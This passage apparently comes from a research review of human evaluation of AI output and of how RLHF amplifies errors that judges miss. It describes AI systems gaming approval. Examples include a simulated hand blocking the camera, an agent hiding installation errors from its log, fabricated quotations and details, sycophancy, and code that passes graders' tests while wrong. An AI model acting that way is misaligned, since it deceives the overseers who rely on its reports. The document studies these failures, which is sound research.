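| Made a general check, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific risk. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. By contrast, 26 of the 28 successful repairs followed a check for something the task required.

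Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Repairing a defect takes time, so making people spend longer might not have helped. How they used the time probably mattered more. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The repair rate for silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, even though participants were no more likely to make extra checks. They aimed their checks better and more often understood the results. Some of this improvement may have come from practice.

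A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, more reliable agents will be harder to oversee, because people will be less likely to notice a defect after a long run of correct work.

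### Confirming what is right and rejecting what is wrong

Reviewing a whole program is laborious, so some researchers have suggested that people review something shorter, such as an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the program's output breaks a specified rule. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well people judge assertions. They showed each of 86 Python programmers ten short functions, with a model-written assertion for every function. Two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers.

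Every assertion that counted as incorrect would reject at least one correct output, so the answers were not a matter of opinion. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

Participants therefore accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, which is their false positive rate. In training, every false positive rewards a mistake. Suppose a model writes correct assertions 90% of the time, and a developer keeps only those that a reviewer accepts. At the rates in this study, about 7% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, compared with 10% without review, and the reviewer would have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

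Some mistakes got past almost everyone. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without duplicates. Its incorrect assertion rejected correct results if a shared item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the people who judged the assertion noticed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person in twelve repaired a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, while nine in twelve repaired the one involving refunds.

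These figures are rough because only about a dozen people judged each item, but they are the best evidence in either study for premise 3, that some mistakes are systematic. A majority vote would not correct such mistakes.

Kaufman and Murali also varied the explanations. Some assertions had no comment, while others had a comment in plain English that was accurate, wrong, too strict or too vague. Comments did not make participants more accurate overall, and even accurate comments did not help significantly compared with no comment. Participants judged less accurately with vague comments, which left out part of the rule, than with accurate ones. Yet vague comments made them more confident than no comment did, with an average rating of 4.25 instead of 3.99.

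### How often experts agree

Professional work often has no answer key, so researchers measure whether experts agree about it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals compared pieces of work from their own field without being told who or what had produced them. The tasks took an experienced professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took more than an hour. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

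How accurate were they? Suppose one piece of work in each pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For this to equal 0.71, $p$ must be about 0.82 or about 0.18. Both values give the same result because people who usually make the same mistake agree as often as people who are usually right.

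Appearance may be one source of shared error. The graders considered style and format as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the best overall results and stood out for aesthetics, such as the layout of its slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. A model can evidently win more comparisons than a more accurate one partly because its work looks better. The experts weren't necessarily wrong, since layout is part of a presentation's quality.

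Mathematical proofs should be easier to judge, because mathematicians share a standard of validity. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, the mathematicians who wrote the questions also classified the errors in the models' answers. Logical errors were the most common, and Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 40% of its responses.

The mistakes were also easy to overlook. A model typically made just one false claim or simplifying assumption, sometimes calling it a "well-known result", and the rest of the proof followed from it. Different models occasionally took the same shortcut, which could look like independent confirmation. The researchers found no evidence that the models knowingly presented flawed proofs.

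Some studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

In *GTBench* (2026), which tests models on graph theory, two experts grading the same proofs agreed only moderately, even though the correctness of a proof is supposed to be clear-cut. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.57 with one style of prompt and 0.52 with another.

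Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had three experts independently rate 280 AI research runs in social science. The experts' average kappa was 0.67, which would mean agreeing on about five in six runs if each had passed half of them.

In the main experiment, the reviewers found critical failures in 72% of the runs that a model carried out from start to finish. The figure was 16% when ordinary code handled the data and statistics and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish. A follow-up suggested that the code and the human approvals each helped. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the approvers spent or whether other people would have made the same decisions, so the study shows that human approval can be useful, but not how accurate it is. In 35% of the runs with approvals, the reviewers still did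 not find the causal argument credible.

Careful grading can reduce both noise and gaps in expertise. To get reliable human grades, *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well automatic graders judge university-level proofs, gave 48 experts only problems from the fields in which they had published. It assigned two graders to each proof whenever possible, and a third expert settled disagreements. However, this process misses mistakes that both graders make, because the third expert reviews only disagreements.

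The mathematicians who graded proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for less than 3% of the proofs. Expert grades can also be wrong. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions, and suggests that the grader may catch details that the experts overlook, although it also misses some high-level errors in logic.

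### Which causes the studies isolate

None of these experiments gave some judges a short deadline and others a long one, so they can't isolate the effect of having too little time. Saunders et al. and Dissanayake et al. let people set their own pace and still saw high error rates, so deadlines can't be the whole explanation. People stop when they think they have done enough, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have. Paying for more hours helps only if judges use them for checks that could reveal a flaw.

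The judges of summaries had the passage and the programmers had the code, so missing information explains little of what went wrong. A clearer example of missing information is the simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp an object because people saw it from only one angle. Dissanayake and colleagues did vary one piece of information, however, by including some defects that failed the tests and others that passed, and people readily noticed the ones that failed. For software, better tests may therefore help more than asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

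The evidence on expertise is mixed. In one study, better programmers repaired more silent defects, but Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experience made people better at judging assertions. Both studies relied on self-reported skill, and neither could assign skill at random. The professionals in *GDPval* judged work from their own occupations and still disagreed with each other 29% of the time, so choosing an expert from the right field doesn't guarantee a correct judgment.

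Only Kaufman and Murali ran a controlled test of presentation, changing the comments while keeping the assertions the same. Their result concerns vague explanations and is little evidence about the effect of length or a confident tone. The confident wording in the flawed proofs may have misled graders too, but nobody tested the same proofs with more hesitant wording. In *GDPval*, better-looking work also differed in content, so the effect of appearance cannot be isolated.

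### Work that nobody can check

In the experiments on summaries and insecure code, the judges mostly failed to find flaws that they or a colleague could have understood. Once someone points to the planted flaw, an ordinary reader can confirm it, and a security specialist can explain what is wrong with the folder check. Casper and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence of a fundamental problem, that people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well, but the results don't establish that.

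This limitation is hard to avoid because researchers can count an error only if someone can establish that it is one, so their figures omit mistakes that no human could recognise. Evidence about how well people judge superhuman work is therefore indirect. In 2022, for example, Bowman and colleagues had non-experts judge answers that experts could check. The non-experts stood in for humanity, and the experts provided the correct answers. But a non-expert can usually learn the relevant concept from an expert, whereas nobody knows how well people could learn the concepts behind a superhuman system's work.

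Even for ordinary work, the error rates don't apply directly. The researchers chose flaws that were hard to notice, which makes judges look worse than they would on typical mistakes. Participants also had little at stake, and one told Dissanayake and colleagues that they would have checked more carefully if the task had been serious. Colleagues, users and further tests at a company might also catch what one reviewer missed. But the tasks were short, and a reviewer who misses a wrong comparison sign in one function may find it much harder to spot the same mistake in a large codebase.

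The flaws were also either planted by people or made by models by chance. Nobody had trained a model on these judges' approval, so the studies measure how often people miss a flaw when training has not favored the flaws they miss.

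## How does training find the mistakes that judges miss?

Training a model on people's approval changes the mix of mistakes it makes. At first, the model makes both glaring and subtle mistakes. Judges reject answers with glaring mistakes, so training makes those rarer, but they miss the subtle mistakes and approve the answers containing them, so those mistakes persist. The model doesn't need to know anything about its judges or intend to fool them, just as bacteria don't intend to resist an antibiotic that kills only the susceptible strains.

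### Selection by approval

Suppose that 50% of a model's answers are right, 40% are obviously wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Judges approve 80% of the right answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the convincingly wrong ones. In each round of training, the developer reweights the three kinds of answer in proportion to their approval rates.

In the first round, the shares become proportional to 50 × 0.8 = 40, 40 × 0.2 = 8 and 10 × 0.9 = 9. These add up to 57, so right answers now make up 40/57 of the total, or 70%. In general, if answers of kind $i$ start with share $p_i$ and have approval rate $a_i$, their share after $t$ rounds is

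$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i\, a_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j p_j\, a_j^{\,t}}.$$

| Round | Right | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Average approval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 57% |
| 1 | 70% | 14% | 16% | 73% |
| 2 | 77% | 4% | 19% | 80% |
| 3 | 77% | 1% | 22% | 82% |
| 6 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 83% |
| 10 | 61% | 0% | 39% | 84% |
| 14 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 85% |

Over the first three rounds, accuracy rises from 50% to 77% because training removes the obvious errors. The remaining errors are convincing, and judges approve them slightly more often than right answers, so accuracy falls to 49% by round 14 and would approach zero with further rounds.

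The average approval rate rises throughout. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by that kind's approval rate divided by the current average, so kinds above the average grow and kinds below it shrink. Judges approve 80% of right answers, so the share of right answers grows only until the average passes 80% in round 3. A developer who saw only the average approval rate would watch it climb from 57% to 85% and have no reason to stop training.

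The judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, rises from 34% to 87% in the first three rounds, even though they are as careful in round 14 as they were at the start. The rate rises because the wrong answers that remain are mostly the ones they tend to approve. Experiments that use planted flaws or an untrained model's mistakes could therefore underestimate how often judges err on a model trained on their approval.

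### When convincing errors win

The ratio of convincing errors to right answers after $t$ rounds is

$$\frac{p_C(t)}{p_R(t)} = \frac{p_C}{p_R}\left(\frac{a_C}{a_R}\right)^{t} = 0.2 \times 1.125^{\,t}.$$

This grows only if $a_C > a_R$, meaning judges approve convincing errors more often than right answers. If they approved 75% of the convincing errors instead of 90%, they would still miss most of them, but accuracy would reach about 93% by round 14. Judges can therefore make many mistakes without training making the model worse, as long as they approve right answers more often than convincing errors.

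In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, the programmers accepted correct assertions more often than incorrect ones, so training on their approval would favour correct assertions on average. But nearly everyone who judged the incorrect assertion about shared list items accepted it. Training would favour such errors if programmers accepted them more often than correct assertions for the same function.

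A wrong answer can win more approval than the right one because it can be whatever the judge finds clear and reassuring, like 183 in the birthday example, while the right answer may be complicated, uncertain or unwelcome.

Convincing errors can overtake right answers even if they are rare at the start. If only one answer in 1,000 were convincingly wrong at first, with half still right, such errors would overtake right answers after about 53 rounds instead of 14, so making them 100 times rarer delays the problem by less than a factor of four. In this calculation, an error that the model never produces cannot be rewarded, although a real model may start producing new kinds of answers as it trains.

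### What the drift penalty has to do with rounds

RLHF doesn't normally run in such neat rounds. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, as the first section explained, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The example multiplies each starting probability by $a^t$, which is the same as $e^{t \log a}$. So if the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, $t$ rounds of reweighting are equivalent to training with

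$$\beta = \frac{1}{t}.$$

Round 3 corresponds to a penalty weight of about 0.33 and round 14 to about 0.07. A weaker penalty has the same effect as more rounds because it lets training push harder towards a high score.

With these rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that judges prefer a convincing error to a right answer in 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, of direct comparisons. This preference is barely above chance, but with enough optimisation it produces a model that is wrong more often than right.

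Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a more general condition. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, but the result applies to any feature of an answer. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. With $\beta$ as the penalty weight, the change in how often the feature appears is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

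A feature becomes more common if, among the starting model's answers, it tends to go with high values of $e^{r/\beta}$. When the penalty is strong, this means that answers with the feature score higher on average, but when it is weak, the exponential magnifies the highest scores, and a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Stronger training can therefore reverse the direction of the change. In the worked example, wrong answers start with an average approval of 34%, against 80% for right ones, and light training makes them rarer, but by round 14 they are more common than at the start. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the worst of three outputs has the highest score but starts with a probability of 2%. At first the score looks informative because it ranks the two common outputs correctly.

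Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more responses made the selected response more likely to agree with the user's mistake on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less likely to on the others.

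The same procedure can make a model more or less accurate, depending on what the scores favour. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who supply the comparisons, and note that OpenAI has partly blamed short-term user feedback for unwelcome changes in a product. But their theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data, and their experiment used reward models that were already trained, so the experiment can't show how much of the bias came from the judges' preferences and how much from the reward models' errors in imitating them.

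### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the same process in a simulated robot hand. Judges watched the robot try to grasp an object, and it learned to fool them by blocking the camera's view of the object instead.

Real and apparent grasps look alike from a single camera angle, but a real grasp is much harder to learn. The fingers have to reach the right place and close around the object, whereas an apparent grasp only requires the hand to be between the camera and the object. Some early attempts probably did that by chance. Once judges preferred those clips, training made the behaviour more common, even though the robot had no concept of a judge or a camera.

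OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The reward model had correctly learned the judges' preferences, since they did prefer the clips in which the hand seemed to grasp the object.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person may read an AI agent's final message and a log, but not every file it opened or web page it visited. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when people see only part of an agent's work.

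In their model, the judge sees a record of what happened and forms beliefs about the events that might have produced it. The judge's approval is the average quality of those possible events, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. A judge can reason sensibly from the record and still be wrong about a particular case. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then favours the policy with the highest average approval $a$, which may not be the policy with the highest average quality $q$.

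The judge can err in two directions. *Overestimation* is the amount by which approval exceeds quality, $\max(0, a-q)$, and *underestimation* is the amount by which it falls short, $\max(0, q-a)$. Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF favours with the policy that is truly best, and define two kinds of failure:

- *Deceptive inflation* occurs if the favoured policy makes the judge overestimate its work more, on average, and looks better as a result.
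- *Overjustification* occurs if the favoured policy makes the judge underestimate its work less, on average, but does worse work.

Neither definition requires any intent to deceive.

In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent has to install a piece of software called CUDA and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6, and leaving the computer alone 0. Installing CUDA is then worth 1 point on average if the agent leaves errors visible and 0 if it hides them.

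If the installation fails and the agent hides the error, the log doesn't mention CUDA, so the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose the judge considers both equally likely and so values the silent log at −3. Hiding errors then seems to be worth (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5 points, more than the 1 point for installing openly, and RLHF trains the agent to hide them. With these values, installing openly would score higher only if the judge were more than two-thirds sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

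A suspicious judge causes overjustification instead. In the second example, an agent installs NumPy, a library for numerical computing, and the log is empty if the installation succeeds. The agent can also produce a long, detailed log, which the judge would rather not read. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points with an empty log and 5 with a long one. If the judge sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 50% chance that the agent installed NumPy, the installation seems to be worth 3 points. RLHF then trains the agent to write the long log, although the empty one is better when the installation succeeds. Lang and colleagues compare this with a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

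A more trusting judge doesn't necessarily solve this, because the log also shows no output if the agent skips the installation. In the researchers' simulation, training with a judge who was 90% confident that no output meant success produced an agent that didn't install NumPy at all. Training with a judge who was only 10% confident produced one that wrote the long log. Installing NumPy without the log output was best in both cases.

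Lang and colleagues proved that, when events fully determine what the judge sees, at least one of these failures must occur if the policy RLHF favours isn't truly best and the truly best policy isn't one RLHF would favour. The main step takes only a few lines. For any policy, let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be its average overestimation and underestimation. Their difference is the gap between average approval and average quality:

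$$\bar{a} - \bar{q} = E^+ - E^-.$$

The favoured policy has higher approval but lower quality than the best policy, so the gap between its approval and quality must be larger. This requires either a larger $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller $E^-$, which is overjustification.

If the developer knows exactly what judges believe when they see a given record, training can account for those beliefs. This adjustment led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. But sometimes the feedback doesn't contain the necessary information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the judge would mind the command.

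Real people don't calculate averages over every possible sequence of events, and the simulations used an artificial judge. The theory shows where the incentive comes from, but experiments with people are needed to show how often ordinary training misleads real judges. The theory is about judges who lack information, but a judge who sees a complete log and can't understand it is in much the same position.

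### Goodhart's law and the rise and fall of quality

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the worked example, approval is a useful measure of the starting model's answers, but it becomes less useful the longer the model trains on it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. Their experiment needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. At each stage, they could compare the smaller model's score with the large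 model's score.

As training went on, true quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the measure of drift in the RLHF penalty. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true quality closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d),$$

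where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, so a smaller $\gamma$ means that training can go further before it starts to do harm. Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Best-of-n sampling followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \gamma d)$, with its own constants. The researchers chose this formula after sampling up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fitted when they sampled 60,000.

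Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues discuss four:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is quality plus random noise, so the top-scoring answers are partly just lucky. If quality and noise are independent and vary equally, half of any gain in score is real. Quality still rises with the score, only more slowly.
- *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the policy produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Longer answers may have been better in the data, for example, but the policy makes them far longer.
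- *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the score depends on something that merely accompanies quality. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in quality mainly to the extremal kind. Accuracy in the worked example falls for a different reason, because the convincing errors are there from the start and judges approve them every time. Their experiment couldn't have shown this, since it defined the labels as the truth. It measured the imitation gap and had no judging gap. They acknowledge this and give the robot hand as an example of what their experiment leaves out.

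### Does quality always fall?

Overoptimisation also affects some newer methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

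More comparisons allow more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. The best amount of drift is therefore about $\log M$. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases the safe amount of drift by half and the achievable gain by about 22%. The formula fitted their own experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the judge.

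True quality sometimes levels off instead of collapsing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies (1–2 billion parameters) with a standard drift penalty and measured quality with two larger reward models. Quality levelled off and stayed roughly flat while the training score kept climbing. By the end, 41–66% of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality.

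Their experiment also illustrates when training favors convincing errors. They used two reward models that couldn't check facts, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, which are both open models. The Qwen-based one tended to score confident details above honest uncertainty. In 97–100% of tests, policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent laws, towns and studies, compared with 83–95% before training. The Llama-based one gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent. Policies trained on it invented far less, but instead of answering ordinary factual questions, they explained how to look up the answer. They left 67% and 98% of such questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% respectively.

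In the same experiment, how often the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion changed little. Both reward models scored agreement about the same as disagreement, so they neither penalised the mistake nor favoured it. The errors that became more common were the ones with higher scores. Wang and colleagues expect that sycophancy would have increased too if a reward model had scored it higher.

### Remedies for the reward model and for the judge

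The standard ways to limit overoptimisation are penalising drift, collecting fresh judgements, and using several reward models. All three work better on the imitation gap than on the judging gap.

**Drift penalties** keep the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In the worked example, a penalty weight of 0.33 would hold accuracy near its peak of 77%. But a developer has to know the accuracy to find that weight, because approval doesn't show where accuracy peaks. A penalty that is too strong also prevents useful learning.

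Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a penalty on divergence from the starting model can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose one output scores a million points too high, and the starting model produces it once in a billion answers. A policy that produces it once in 100,000 answers raises its average score by about 10 points, even if its other answers don't improve. The divergence stays below 0.0001, so the penalty barely increases.

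If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, then under some further assumptions, loosening the penalty keeps improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues found that the open reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, but they doubt that the errors are independent in practice. In the worked example, judges' errors aren't independent of quality, because the answers that judges overrate most are wrong. Enough training still drives accuracy towards zero there, even though approval rates can't exceed 100% and so no answer can have an enormous error.

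**Fresh judgements** help when the policy starts giving answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Christiano and colleagues used them to fix the endless rallies in Pong. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, although a little remained and most methods improved little after the third round. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the policy from its original state each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version had trouble recovering.

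The new labels in Wolf and colleagues' study came from a reward model that counted as the truth, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Fresh labels from people who make systematic errors would repeat those errors. Accuracy falls in the worked example even though the feedback is perfectly fresh, since every round uses the judges' actual approval rates rather than a reward model that could go out of date.

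**Several reward models** can compensate for one another's mistakes if they fail in different places. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they disagreed more about the outputs of a policy trained on one of them. Combining five models, for example by lowering the score where they disagreed, reduced reward hacking. This worked best when the models had been trained separately from the start.

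Combinations of reward models still failed when all the members shared a mistake. Policies learned to write summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was overall quality, and assistants overused stock formats. Combining reward models can also give worse results than using one. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two reward models' scores, its answers beat the starting model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% for a policy trained on one reward model.

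This method can't correct the judges' mistakes, even if the reward models are perfectly diverse. Models that have all learned accurately from the same people will all give the convincing error the higher score, so their agreement doesn't reveal it.

Developers can also correct a bias directly, but only if they know about it. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest reduction in the score for agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Applying this correction requires a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

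Adding some feedback from a better judge does address the judging gap. Wang and colleagues occasionally replaced the training score with the score they treated as true quality, and penalised answers that the training score had overrated. With the average penalty held constant, frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones. Checking 20% of answers raised the win rate against the starting model from 67% to 71%, while checking 2% made almost no difference. They also tried checking only answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount, and found weak signs that the policy learned to keep the disagreement just under that limit.

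These checks resemble the thorough inspections that Amodei and colleagues proposed for the office robot, and both depend on access to the true score. The researchers could look it up whenever they wanted. On a hard-to-evaluate task, somebody has to produce that score, and the people who could do so may be scarce, expensive or unavailable.

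## Does ordinary RLHF teach models to mislead the people who grade them?

To test whether training on approval makes a model's errors harder to catch, researchers have to train a model on an imperfect score and have people judge its work before and after. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with 45 judges and about 150 hours of human judging. The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, presents its training as standard RLHF, but researchers who later inspected the code disagree.

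### Two tasks and three training scores

In the first task, the model reads a passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and writes an argument for its choice. The questions come from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Three to five people with no time limit determined each correct answer. In the second task, the model writes a Python program to solve a puzzle from the APPS collection. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of the puzzle's tests, of which there are 34 on average.

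For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a task-specific reward model, which predicted people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. They trained another with a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they used a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They chose two because judges in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between judges.

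The 35 judges of the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer, enough time to read about a fifth of an average passage at 250 words a minute. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

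### More approval without more right answers

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed:

| Training score | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

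The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same questions. With the task-specific reward model, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the judges had become careless. Judges of the reading task used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model. Judges of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two reading experiments, and for nine of the ten judges of programs. The programming result only just reached statistical significance, though, because there were so few judges.

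In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of an imperfect score. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests the errors became more convincing because the scores were imperfect, not because of reinforcement learning in general.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with made-up quotations full of figures. The judges explained their verdicts in writing, and one agreed with the model because the "statement and statistics" pointed to that answer,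 although the figures were about national economies, not publishers' income.

Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and drifted into defending the other, which revealed that something was wrong. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler. It also quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, which can mislead even a judge who looks them up.

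Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a judge wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one case, a program passed all of the judge's tests but failed 73% of the official ones. The wrong programs written after RLHF were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small, separately named pieces of code), so judges relied more on testing.

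Many judges began by looking for code that breaks in unusual cases, but this shortcut also stopped working after training. In one puzzle, the program had to work out whether a ticket clerk who starts with no money can give every customer change. A judge quickly rejected the untrained model's program because it used the two previous customers to handle each new one, which fails at the front of the queue. The trained model's program had no such obvious weakness and passed all five tests the judge wrote, but it was still wrong.

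### What the training code left out

To build on this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training with the general reward model in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track). They found the same pattern of a rising score and slightly falling accuracy, but the trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

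The code turned out to cut each passage to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it estimated that about 86–88% did not. The reward model had even less information. Its input included the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but none of the passage, so it couldn't check quotations or determine which answer was right.

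If a policy usually can't produce the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can improve little except how convincing the policy's answers sound.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't take in such long texts, so they used Llama 3.1 as the policy instead. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions so that it would distinguish quotations that matched the passage from those that did not. Accuracy now rose along with the training score, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

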